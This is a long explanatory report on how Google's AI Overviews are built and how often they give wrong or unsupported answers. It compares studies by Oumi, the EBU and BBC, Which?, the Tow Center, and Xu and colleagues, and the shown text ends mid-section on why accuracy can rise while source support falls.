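# Wrong answers in AI search summaries: how often they occur, why, and who is responsible

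## What are AI search summaries, and how are they made?

An AI search summary is a short text that a language model generates in reply to a search, and that the search engine shows above or in place of its list of results. A language model is a program that is trained on a very large body of text and then produces new text one small piece at a time. The best known of these summaries is Google's AI Overview. Google now often answers a question with a few paragraphs of this text, with links to web pages beside them, above the usual results. Many of these answers are right, but others contain falsehoods written in the same confident tone, and some of the people they describe falsely have sued Google.

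### From a query to a summary

Google's most recent description of the process is *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a page for website owners from November 2026. Schwartz (2026) quotes its main steps in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. The search "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", which Google uses as an example, illustrates these steps.

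Google's software first determines whether to show a summary. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) gives two conditions: the summary should add something to the ordinary results, and the system should have high confidence in its quality. Google tries not to show Overviews on highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics. They may also be missing for breaking news and for unusual searches on which the web has little good material. But Google does not publish the thresholds, as *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) points out, so outsiders can learn them only by running searches and counting how often summaries appear. Part of the decision may also come later, since Google runs further checks on a finished response before showing it.

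A question about a weedy lawn is harmless and has many parts, so suppose the system decides to write a summary. Google's ordinary ranking system finds the best matches in the index, Google's stored record of the web. The model may then run related searches, a technique called "query fan-out". Google's guide for website owners suggests that, for the lawn question, these might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The system can use a page only if it is in the index, Google is allowed to show an extract from it, and the site's owner has not opted out.

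Google passes the model snippets, which are short extracts from the pages in the ranked results. If the model receives only these snippets, a qualification further down the page is lost before the model starts writing.

A customised version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, composes the answer from this material. It works alongside the ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things. According to Google, the model writes the answer first, then cites and links to pages that support it, a step Google calls corroboration. Which of those links a reader sees depends on relevance, quality, page layout and Google's wish for varied sources. The visible links are therefore a selection and may not match the full set of extracts used to write the answer. The Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected had a median of eight references, ranging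 from one to 32. In May 2026 Google announced that it would place more links next to the passages they support, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Search Now Shows More Links*.

Google puts the finished Overview above the other results, with a short warning. *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, a Google help page, gives the wording as "AI responses may include mistakes" and states more bluntly further down that Overviews "can and will make mistakes". Readers cannot switch the feature off. After each search they can choose a "Web" filter that leaves only text links, but they have to know it exists.

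### Why Google expected less invention

Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation; Google also uses the word "grounding". It is used because a language model on its own answers from patterns that training has left in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that make it up. If the training text held little about a subject, or if the facts have changed since, the model can still produce a fluent sentence, because all it does is produce likely text. When such a sentence has no factual basis, it is usually called a "hallucination".

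Fetching pages changes the model's task from recall to something closer to reading comprehension. The opening hours or the dose of a medicine are already in the fetched text, so the model only has to find them and put them into a sentence. The text can also be far more recent than the training data. Since every statement is supposed to be based on a page, readers who doubt a statement can check the page it came from.

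That expectation was reasonable, but the method does not guarantee a correct answer. The model still builds its answer piece by piece, influenced by its training as well as the extracts, and it can add a detail that none of the extracts contain. Earlier research reviewed by Xu and colleagues found that grounding does not eliminate hallucinations or wrong citations. The model can also repeat an error by accurately rewording a page that is wrong, a problem that better models do not automatically fix.

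### Errors, unsupported claims and omissions

Those two weaknesses produce different kinds of fault, which people discussing AI search often confuse. Suppose the Overview on weedy lawns cites a single gardening blog. The blogger recommends sprinkling table salt on dandelions and says it won't harm the grass. The Overview repeats this advice and adds that dandelions grow back if part of the root stays in the ground, which isn't on the blog.

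The advice about salt is a *factual error* because salt damages grass, even though the cited page fully supports the advice. The remark about roots is true, but it is an *unsupported claim* because the cited page does not support it. Someone who checked the Overview only against that page would flag the remark about roots but miss the error about salt, which a gardener would catch.

Now suppose the blogger also recommends a weedkiller, with a warning never to use it on newly sown grass, and the Overview includes the recommendation but not the warning. Every sentence can be true and have a source, but a reader who follows the advice may still kill a new lawn. This fault is an *omission*, which means the summary leaves out something the reader needed. Omissions are the hardest of the faults to count, because a checker has to know what should have been there.

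The research label "omitted" adds to the confusion. Xu and colleagues sort the statements in Overviews by their relation to the cited pages, and they use "omitted" for statements that those pages do not address. The label therefore describes a kind of unsupported claim, not a missing warning. In one of their examples, an Overview said that readers could buy tickets for the 2026 Coachella festival on a site called AXS. None of the cited pages mentioned AXS, though it may still have sold tickets.

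### The launch in 2024 and the spread since

Google introduced the Search Generative Experience, a forerunner of AI Overviews, as an opt-in experiment in May 2023, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication. In May 2024, at its annual developer conference, the company announced AI Overviews for everyone in the United States. Within about two weeks, screenshots of absurd answers had spread across social media. One Overview suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza, and another answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?"

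Google responded in a blog post that many of the screenshots were fake, including some with dangerous advice about smoking in pregnancy, but that others were real. Its central claim was that Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" in the way other products built on language models might, because they show only information that top web results back up. According to Google, when an Overview is wrong, the system has usually misread the query, misread a nuance of language on a page, or found too little good material.

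Practically nobody had asked the question about rocks before, and hardly anyone had written about it seriously. Google calls such a gap a "data void". A geological software company had republished a satirical piece on the subject on its website, and the Overview linked to that piece. For the answer about glue, Google pointed to sarcastic and trolling posts on discussion forums.

In terms of the lawn example, both answers were factual errors but not inventions, so Google's defence holds for these two cases. But it is little help to someone who got the pizza advice, because it makes no difference to them whether the model made it up or copied it from a joke.

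In the same post, Google wrote that its own tests found Overviews about as accurate as featured snippets, the extracts from web pages that it had long shown at the top of some results, but it gave no accuracy figure for either. It also reported violations of its content policies on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an Overview. That figure covers harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited material, not ordinary errors such as a wrong date or name.

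Google wrote that it had made more than a dozen technical improvements, including better detection of nonsensical queries, limits on satire and user-written content, and tighter rules for health topics. In its 2025 document, Google again wrote that AI Overviews generally do not hallucinate as other products might, but it conceded that its newer conversational search could "in rare cases" present inaccurate information with confidence.

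The episode did not slow the rollout. Overviews expanded from seven countries in 2024 to 229 countries and territories in 2025, according to a count cited by Xu and colleagues. Google reported more than a billion users in March 2025. The latest official figure, from Google's chief executive in *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026), is over 2.5 billion monthly active users in May 2026. This figure counts each person once a month, however many Overviews they see.

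### How often a summary appears

The best recent evidence on how often Google shows AI Overviews comes from outside the company. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues took the queries that Google listed as trending in the United States, across 19 subject categories, and ran them through an automated browser with no search history. An Overview appeared for 7,583 of the 55,393 queries, or 13.7%. The rate was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for all others.

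| Trending queries, US, March–April 2026 | Number | Share with an Overview |
|---|---|---|
| All | 55,393 | 13.7% |
| Phrased as a question | 4,198 | 64.7% |
| Beginning with "how" | 535 | 84.3% |
| Beginning with "who" | 353 | 47.9% |
| Not phrased as a question | 51,195 | 9.5% |
| Science | 1,560 | 39.9% |
| Health | 278 | 26.6% |
| Sports | 28,446 | 9.8% |
| Law and government | 2,924 | 9.6% |
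| Politics | 2,166 | 7.5% |

Longer queries were also more likely to produce an Overview. Among queries that were not questions, 38.7% of those with six or more words produced one, compared with 9.9% of single-word queries. So people who write to a search engine as they would to a person see the most machine-written answers. Xu and colleagues suggest that these people may often be the less experienced searchers.

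The low rate for politics is consistent with Google's stated caution about sensitive subjects. The rate for health is less consistent with it, at almost double the average, though the health sample is small. Overviews also appear on major news days. On 2 April, when the Artemis II mission launched, 32.1% of the trending queries produced one, although many of those queries may have been background questions with settled answers. Xu and colleagues interpret the differences between topics as editorial choices that Google does not disclose.

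The 13.7% figure comes from trending queries, so it does not represent Google searches as a whole. Trending queries lean heavily towards current events, and just over half of this sample was about sports, where Overviews are uncommon. A sample with more "how" and "why" questions would give a much higher figure.

### Answers nobody asked for

Several other products write answers from fetched pages, including Microsoft's search engine Bing. Perplexity, a start-up, built its whole search product around answers with citations, and OpenAI offers ChatGPT search inside its chatbot. Google's second product is AI Mode, which has a separate tab, takes follow-up questions and answers in prose far more often than ordinary search does. It also searches more widely. PPC Land reports that Nick Fox, a Google executive, has spoken of tens, hundreds or even thousands of simultaneous sub-queries for one request.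 An Overview is an ordinary search with a few extra queries and an added summary, as a Google engineer explained in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)*.

Unlike nearly all of these, the Overview appears without the reader choosing it. Someone who opens a chatbot has decided to consult a machine and has probably heard that it can be wrong, but someone who searches Google for web pages gets the summary anyway, in the most prominent position on a page that many people have trusted for years. Xu and colleagues note that many readers may not realise that a machine wrote the answer. The Overview also does most of the comparison of sources before the reader sees anything, whereas readers given only a list of links had to compare the sources themselves and decide which to believe.

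Google is now making AI Overviews and AI Mode harder to tell apart. Since May 2026, readers have been able to type a follow-up question under an Overview and continue in AI Mode, as Google announced in *A new era for AI Search*. Two months later, Pichai (2026) called them "one seamless Search experience" in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, and in November Haynes (2026) concluded in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* that both were merging with traditional search into a single product. However, Google noted in an earlier version of its guide for website owners that the two may use different models and techniques, and so give different answers and links for the same query. A test of AI Mode is therefore weak evidence about Overviews, even when readers move from one to the other without noticing.

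## How often are the answers wrong?

In the best-known test of Google's AI Overviews, 91% gave the right answer in February 2026, up from 85% the previous October. Oumi, an AI start-up, ran the test for The New York Times, which published the results in April 2026. The Times article, which also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, estimated from the remaining 9% that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google replied that the study had "serious holes". Its criticism of the percentage has some merit, but Google overstates it, and the hourly figure is much less reliable than the percentage.

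### How Oumi tested Google

Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of 4,326 short factual questions with one correct answer each. It asked Google these questions in October 2025, when Gemini 2 was answering the most complex queries, and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. One error reported in the Times article was the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The Overview gave 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986.

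Webb (2026) describes the procedure in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. A program typed each question into Google through an ordinary browser. If no Overview appeared, it waited a minute and tried again, several times if necessary. It then took a screenshot, and other software converted the image to text. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, marked this text right or wrong by comparing it with SimpleQA's reference answer. Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, separately judged whether the cited pages supported each statement, and the Overviews did much worse on that test.

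The evidence covers fewer answers than the 4,326 searches. Oumi analysed an Overview only if every citation linked to a specific passage and Oumi's software could find that passage on the page. In the February round this left 1,609 Overviews, 1,472 right and 137 wrong. Oumi needed the passages only to check the citations, so it dropped many Overviews whose answers GPT-5 could have graded. It is unknown whether those were better or worse than the rest.

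The improvement between the two rounds is less certain than the February result because only 158 questions produced usable Overviews both times. On those, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, so wrong answers fell from about 17 to nine or ten. Some of that may be luck, because Google can answer a query correctly and then get the same query wrong seconds later. This variation mostly averages out over 1,609 questions, but it makes a particular mistake harder to verify because the answer may have changed.

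Oumi also has a commercial interest in the results, since Webb's post advertises its platform for building models like HallOumi. The post's title calls half of all Overviews untrustworthy, a label that includes correct answers with one unsupported detail. But the 91% figure does not depend on that label, and Oumi published enough about its method for others to find the weak points.

### What SimpleQA asks

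*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains how OpenAI made the test. People OpenAI calls AI trainers wrote questions that each had a single answer that would not change over time, and linked to a page that supported it. They then looked at answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to write a different question if none of the four answers was wrong. A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two agreed.

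This procedure produced a lot of obscure trivia questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 and which US television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, got 38.2% of the questions right.

SimpleQA is meant to test what a model can answer from memory, without searching the web. An Overview can look up the answer, which is usually not hard to find, since Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of the questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* argues that choosing questions a model had failed raises the error rate. That is certainly true for a model working from memory, but much less so for one that can search.

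In *SimpleQA Verified*, Google researchers Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) built a corrected version of the test and found that models given tools such as search did almost perfectly on it. They give no exact figure, and a model with time to search repeatedly is not directly comparable to an Overview. Still, their result suggests that 91% is less impressive than it would be on a memory test.

### Errors in the answer key

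Ortiz's article *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* includes Google's fuller statement. The company objects that Oumi used "one AI to grade another", that SimpleQA is old and full of errors, and that its questions do not resemble real searches.

SimpleQA contains some errors. OpenAI had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions, and its automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. Wei and colleagues checked those 56 by hand and attributed 28 to errors in the questions or reference answers, so they estimated the test's error rate at about 3%. One faulty question asked what year a fair exhibited John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the fair had exhibited it in both 2014 and 2015.

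Haas and colleagues found more problems with SimpleQA. It had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Its grading rules for numbers were so strict that an answer of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 counted as wrong because the reference answer was 2,111,578. The team removed near-duplicates, dropped or corrected disputed questions, and allowed a margin of error on some numbers, leaving 1,000 questions.

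Webb replies to Google that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. That is true, but it is a poor defence of the original. Haas and colleagues tracked the score of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, through each stage of the work. Dealing with the disputed questions and the numbers raised it from 54.0 to 58.4. They then removed questions that all the leading models had answered correctly, to keep the test hard, and the score fell to 55.6. The corrections therefore raised the score by about four points, and the later removal of questions offset most of that gain.

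It is unclear how much a corrected key would raise the Overviews' score. A wrong reference answer lowers a system's score only when the system answered correctly, so this should happen more often to an accurate system than to one that gets half the questions right. Haas and colleagues had also favoured questions that models got wrong, and bad reference answers are probably more common among those than in SimpleQA as a whole. If OpenAI's estimate of 3% is about right, the Overviews might gain up to three points.

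### One model grading another

According to Webb, GPT-5 graded the answers and HallOumi++ only checked the citations, though Ortiz presents Google's complaint about AI graders as a complaint about HallOumi. GPT-5 was given the reference answer, which made its task much easier than deciding unaided whether something is true. Marking the Marley answer wrong only required comparing 1987 with 1986. Wei and colleagues read 300 answers that their own automatic grader had marked, and disagreed with it on two.

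However, Overviews are harder to grade than one-line answers. Haas and colleagues found that an automatic grader was least consistent when an answer added extra information, approximated a number or hedged, and Overviews often do these things. When nearly all the answers are right, even rare grading errors can make up a large share of those marked wrong. Of the 56 answers from OpenAI's third trainer that the grader marked wrong, 15 were correct. Oumi's staff checked some of the grading by hand, but the only sample Webb describes in detail contained 25 Overviews and concerned HallOumi, not GPT-5.

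Bad reference answers and grading errors together lowered the human trainer's score by 4.3 percentage points. If they lowered the Overviews' score by as much, the true error rate on these questions would be between 4% and 5%, about half the published figure. This estimate is rough because GPT-5 is probably a better grader than the one OpenAI used in 2024, and Oumi made some allowance for its graders' mistakes.

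Some of the errors are certainly Google's, though, rather than mistakes in SimpleQA. When asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, an Overview stated that there was no record of his induction, even though it linked to the organisation's website, which lists him.

### Test questions and real searches

Google said the test questions were unrealistic, and few people do ask it when a Colombian town was founded. Maarten Sap, who works on language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that Google's point was "somewhat valid". But he defended Oumi's use of the normal search page, since researchers usually have no other way to test these products.

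More realistic questions could raise or lower the error rate. Popular factual questions should be easier than SimpleQA's, because more pages answer them. But SimpleQA has no requests for advice or explanations, and Xu and colleagues found that Google shows Overviews most often for queries beginning with "how". SimpleQA's rules also exclude facts that might change, so it cannot detect errors like the one Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, found late in 2025. He asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. According to the Overview, there were no credible reports of his death, but a news headline about it appeared directly below.

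Oumi's accuracy figure also covers only one fact per Overview. The 1,609 Overviews contained 4,876 claims, about three each, but GPT-5 checked only whether each Overview answered the question correctly. The other claims could be false without affecting the 91%, and there is reason to worry about them. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) describes a test of 16 language models, which often gave different answers when asked for a fact alone and as part of a longer request. A model may give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it directly and still get it wrong in an account of his life.

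Google's own tests do not show how often Overviews are wrong in real searches. One part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a factuality test from Google, started with questions that reflected the interests of many users but kept only those that were difficult for models. Google also published a test in which Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time. It told the Times that Overviews are more accurate because they draw on search results, but it gave no figure. Google could draw a random sample of real searches from its records and have people check the Overviews. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, complained to Ortiz that Google has published no comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data.

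### From 9% to millions an hour

Google handles more than five trillion searches a year. In *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, Chandler (2026) assumed that half of them produce an Overview and that 9% of those Overviews are wrong. At five trillion searches, that gives 225 billion wrong answers a year, or about 26 million an hour. TechSpot's figure of 57 million an hour requires an Overview on every search and an error in one of every ten.

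Xu and colleagues found Overviews on only 13.7% of trending queries. Combining that figure with Oumi's 9% error rate gives an estimate of about 7 million wrong answers an hour.

| Assumed share of searches with an Overview | Assumed share of Overviews that are wrong | Wrong answers a year | Wrong answers an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 500 billion | 57 million |
| 50% | 9% | 225 billion | 26 million |
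| 13.7% | 9% | 62 billion | 7 million |
| 13.7% | 2% | 14 billion | 1.6 million |

The last row shows what happens if Overviews are far more accurate on everyday searches than on SimpleQA. The 2% is an illustration, not an estimate from any study.

These totals are all estimates. The 9% error rate comes from 137 wrong answers to trivia questions, and Oumi's study doesn't show that it holds for ordinary Google searches. The share of searches with an Overview is also uncertain, because Chandler's 50% is an assumption and the 13.7% covers only trending queries. At a 9% error rate, Overviews would have to appear on about two in five searches to produce even 20 million wrong answers an hour.

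A real measurement would also have to weight each query by how often people search for it, since some wrong answers reach a million people and others, such as one about the Rosenblatt Award, may reach almost nobody. But the last row of the table suggests that the Times was right to worry about scale, even if its hourly figure is too high. With five trillion searches a year, a system that is right 98% of the time can still give more than a million wrong answers an hour.

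### Other tests and what they count as wrong

Tests of other products have produced much higher figures, partly because they count different things. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists judged chatbots' answers to questions about the news. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes a test in which experts from the British consumer group Which? marked answers to everyday questions. Which? ran a smaller test on personal finance in 2026. An older result comes from *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, which Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published in the *Columbia Journalism Review* in March 2025.

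| Test | Products | Material | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb (Oumi), February 2026 | AI Overviews | 1,609 SimpleQA questions | Wrong answer to the question asked | 9% |
| EBU and BBC, May–June 2025 | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | 2,709 answers to 30 news questions | Significant accuracy problem | 20% |
| Same study | Same | Same | Any significant problem | 45% |
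| Laughlin (Which?), September 2025 | AI Overviews and five chatbots | 40 consumer questions | Experts' marks on five criteria | Overviews: 70 out of 100 |
| Which?, 2026 | AI Overviews and four chatbots | 15 finance questions | Experts' marks on five criteria | Overviews: 63 out of 100 |
| Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025 | Eight AI search tools | 200 extracts from news articles | Failure to identify the article correctly | Over 60% |

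For the news study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the questions to the free versions of the four chatbots in 14 languages. The 45% figure includes missing context, opinion presented as fact and, most often, poor sourcing. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, almost entirely because of poor sourcing. The four chatbots were much closer on accuracy, with problems in 18% to 22% of their answers.

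That accuracy figure is the closest equivalent to Oumi's 9%, but it includes misquotations as well as wrong facts. Facts in the news also change, unlike those in SimpleQA. Three of the chatbots named Francis as the current pope weeks after he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him, and one of them, Copilot, gave the date of his death in the same answer.

Results varied with the question. Significant problems other than sourcing appeared in 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 47% of those about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. A tester who asks about settled facts instead of a developing story can therefore find about a fifth as many problems in the same products, which makes any single error rate for AI search hard to believe.

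Two features of the study probably pushed its figures up. The journalists asked the chatbots to use their own broadcaster's reporting where possible, which added an instruction the chatbots could fail to follow. The broadcasters also have a stake in the outcome, and in the study's press release, EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), they urge regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity. But journalists reading whole answers can catch misleading wording that an automatic comparison with a reference answer would miss.

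The BBC had already run a similar test, using paid versions of some of the products. Among BBC answers alone, the share with significant problems of any kind fell from 51% of 362 answers in December 2024 to 37% of 237 answers in May and June 2025. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. Several generations of models have appeared since.

The Which? tests did include AI Overviews, and their questions were closer to what people search for. The experts gave marks for qualities such as clarity and ethical responsibility as well as accuracy, so a score of 70 does not mean that 30% of the answers were false. Perplexity came first in 2025 and Meta AI last, with 55, according to DIGIT. The score for Overviews covers fewer questions than the others because Google showed an Overview for only 28 of the 40.

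One of the mistakes concerned slow broadband. In Britain, customers whose provider has signed a voluntary code can leave their contract without a penalty if speeds fall below what the provider promised. The Overview didn't mention the code and suggested that anyone could leave any contract. A reader who believed this could be charged for leaving early.

In the 2026 finance test by Which?, Overviews scored 61% for accuracy and gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample. The objection is fair, because two or three bad answers can move the average of so few questions by several points. The overall score was lower than in 2025, but Which? used different questions and slightly different criteria, so the drop is not evidence that Overviews got worse.

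The Tow Center's figure of over 60%, widely cited as an error rate for AI search, comes from an unusual task. Researchers gave each tool an extract from a news article and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Search Fails at Citation* (2025), an answer counted as completely correct only if it had all four. *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* (Nolan, 2025) reports error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Search Engine Land's list of the tools tested includes Gemini but not AI Overviews. The test shows that the tools of early 2025 were bad at tracing quotations and seldom indicated when they had failed, but few people search by pasting in a paragraph of an article.

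### Compared with what?

None of these results shows whether people would have done better without the summaries. The Decoder criticizes the Oumi study on this point, arguing that ordinary websites contain errors too and that what matters is whether readers end up with more correct information or less. Google compared the summaries with featured snippets in 2024 but gave no figures. NHS Knowledge and Library Services, which supports health staff in England, asked testers to compare Overviews with the ordinary results for the same searches, but it collected only 13 sets of responses, too few to give a reliable rate.

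For a rough comparison with a person, OpenAI's third trainer looked up the answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions and scored 94.4% with an automatic grader, about three points above the Overviews in February 2026. After Wei and colleagues excluded the grader's errors and the faulty questions, 13 mistakes remained, or 1.3%. Seven were incomplete answers, and six contradicted the source the trainer had cited. The comparable estimate for Overviews is the 4% to 5% worked out above, so on this evidence they made mistakes three or four times as often as a careful person.

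That comparison favors the person. The third trainer saw only questions whose answers two other trainers had already agreed on, which removed the questions people find most confusing. The trainer's task was also to find the right answer and cite a source. Someone glancing at a list of links on a phone would probably make more than 13 mistakes in 1,000, perhaps more than the Overviews do, but none of these studies tested that.

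## Do the cited pages support the answers?

The links beside an AI Overview are meant to let readers check it. In the largest study of how well this works, Xu and colleagues found that the linked pages failed to support about one claim in nine. Oumi's study for The New York Times found a much higher rate, 56%, but it counted whole Overviews instead of single claims and probably used a stricter judge.

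An Overview's links may not help a reader check its answer. The Overview that gave the wrong opening year for the museum at Bob Marley's home had three links, according to the Miami Herald article. One led to a Facebook page where Marley's daughter Cedella had posted photos of a visit, with no opening date. Another led to a travel blog that was inexact about the date, and the third to a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. A reader who followed all three could not have confirmed the year, even if the Overview had given the right one.

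### Checking one claim at a time

To measure how well cited pages support an answer, researchers split the answer into single claims, fetch the pages, compare each claim with them, and check a sample by hand. Xu and colleagues used xAI's model Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning to split the answers and compare the claims with the pages.

The model extracted 13 claims from one of their Overviews, which was about the 2026 NFL Draft, where American football teams pick new players. Two claims came from the first sentence, one with the dates and the city and one with the two main venues. Each claim had to make sense on its own, and the researchers instructed the model to leave out opinions and advice. In the lawn example, it would have skipped the advice to sprinkle salt on dandelions but kept the statement that salt does not harm grass.

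The model then compared every claim with the text of the pages the Overview cited and gave it one of five labels.

| Label | What the cited pages contain | Example of a claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Direct support | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 82,933 | 84.6% |
| Vague | Support in broader or less exact terms | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. | 4,271 | 4.4% |
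| Ambiguous | Conflicting information | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 (another page has 2023) | 1,367 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A contradiction | Artemis II orbits the Moon (it only loops around it) | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Nothing on the point | Coachella tickets are available on AXS | 6,840 | 7.0% |

The table covers 98,020 claims from 7,491 Overviews. The first two labels count as support and make up 89.0% of the claims; the other 11.0% are unsupported. Early AI search engines seem to have done much worse. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a paper on citation failures, mentions an audit in which the sources fully supported only 51.5% of cited statements.

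A claim labeled "incorrect" can still be true, because the cited page may be wrong, and an "omitted" claim may well be true. But both are awkward for Google, which says Overviews show only information that top web results back up. Google could answer that it shows only a selection of links, so the support may be on a page the reader doesn't see. That might explain many of the omitted claims, but it is a weak defense for the 2,609 claims that a linked page contradicts.

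### Errors in the check itself

Two people tested the splitting by reading 100 Overviews and the 1,379 claims the model had drawn from them. Only 24 of the claims were faulty, but the model had missed 273 facts, about one in six. The NFL list, for example, includes the broadcasters ABC, NFL Network and ESPN Deportes but omits ESPN, which was listed first in the Overview.

Two people also judged 100 of the labelled claims, 20 for each label, and their labels matched the model's on 98. In the other two cases, the model had overstated the support for the claim. However, the two people worked from the same downloaded text as the model, so they could not notice support on a page that the software had never fetched.

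The main weakness of the 11% figure is that the software skipped social media and video sites, which account for 14.2% of the links. Of the claims labelled incorrect or omitted, 59.9% came from Overviews with at least one such link. Xu and colleagues calculate that the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3% if the skipped pages supported all those claims. That assumption is too generous to Google, because a claim that one page contradicts would become ambiguous under the study's rules, not supported, if a YouTube video agreed with it. Assuming that the skipped pages support only the omitted claims gives about 6.7%.

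Some pages had also changed by the time the software read them, often hours or days after Google wrote the Overview. In the climate category, where many searches were about the weather, only 48% of the claims appeared to have support. The Overviews had taken temperatures and forecasts from Google's live feeds, and the cited pages had since changed. The researchers therefore treat their figure for unsupported claims as an upper limit. Allowing for both problems, the true rate is probably between 5% and 11%, provided the missed facts were no worse supported than the rest.

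The links also change, which makes an answer harder to check later. When the same query produced an Overview on two different dates, the two Overviews had exactly the same links in only 0.24% of cases.

### From single claims to whole Overviews

The Overviews in this study contained about 13 claims each. If every claim had an 11% chance of lacking support, independently of the others, the chance that all 13 were supported would be 0.89^13, or about 22%. About 78% of Overviews would therefore contain at least one unsupported claim.

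In fact, 58.1% of the 7,491 Overviews had at least one unsupported claim. The other 3,141 had support for every claim, almost twice as many as the calculation predicts. One reason is that failures cluster. The 10,816 unsupported claims fell in 4,350 Overviews, an average of about two and a half in each, whereas independent failures would have spread them over some 5,800. In 205 Overviews more than half the claims lacked support, and in 64 all of them did. Some clustering is to be expected because the claims in an Overview share sources. If the software can't read a page, or the page has changed, all the claims based on it can fail together. The same may happen when Google's system misunderstands the query.

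The other reason is that Overviews differ in length. At an 11% failure rate, an Overview with four claims would have a 37% chance of containing an unsupported claim, and one with 25 would have a 95% chance. Each additional claim raises the risk by less than the one before, so a mix of short and long Overviews averaging 13 claims would include fewer with an unsupported claim than the same number of Overviews with exactly 13 claims each.

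The 58% figure also makes the typical Overview sound worse than it was. In the median Overview, the cited pages supported 93% of the claims, or about 14 out of 15.

### Would better sources help?

Xu and colleagues found that Overviews based on respected sites were hardly better supported than the rest, which suggests that giving the model better pages would do little to reduce unsupported claims. They used a website credibility score that combines ratings by experts and the public and runs from 0 to 1. Reuters scores 1.000, The New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The correlation between source credibility and claim support was about 0.045, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

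Whether a cited page supports an answer depends on how the model uses the page. A model can add unsupported details when it summarizes a Reuters report as easily as when it summarizes a hobby blog. The researchers conclude that better sourcing alone is unlikely to reduce the rate of unsupported claims.

Sources still affect accuracy. The Overview about eating rocks drew on a satirical page, and choosing a better page would have prevented that error. Errors that the model introduces need a different remedy, such as checking the finished text against the pages and deleting claims they do not support.

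The credibility score was available for only 60.5% of the links, and it applies mostly to whole sites, so it can't distinguish a careful article from a careless one on the same site. In Oumi's data, wrong Overviews cited Facebook 7% of the time and right ones 5%, according to the Miami Herald article. That small difference weakly suggests that poor sources also explain few of the factual errors, but Facebook is only one site.

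### Oumi's rise from 37% to 56%

Oumi treated an Overview as fully supported only if its sources backed every claim in it. For the 158 questions common to both rounds, the share of Overviews that gave the right answer but contained at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% in October 2025 to 56% in February 2026. The share that were both right and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

In Webb's breakdown, the 37% and 56% are shares of all 158 Overviews, right and wrong, though the Times article presented them as shares of the correct ones. Among the correct Overviews alone, the share rose from about 42% to 60%. In the larger February sample, 842 of the 1,472 correct Overviews, or 57%, contained an unsupported claim.

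The rise is about 30 of the 158 Overviews, which is hard to attribute to chance. Only seven or eight more Overviews were accurate on the same questions.

But Webb does not give the number of claims per Overview in each round. If Gemini 3 wrote longer Overviews than Gemini 2, each one had more claims that could lack support. For example, if the sources back 80% of claims and claims fail independently, an Overview with two claims is fully supported 64% of the time, and one with three claims only 51%. Longer answers could therefore explain part of the rise, even if the sources backed individual claims as often as before.

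### How accuracy can rise while support falls

One possible explanation is that newer models tend to have memorized more of the facts that SimpleQA tests. If Gemini 3 has the year of an award in its parameters, it can give the correct year while linking to a page that discusses the award but doesn't mention the year. An older model that had never learned the year would have needed a page that included it to answer correctly.

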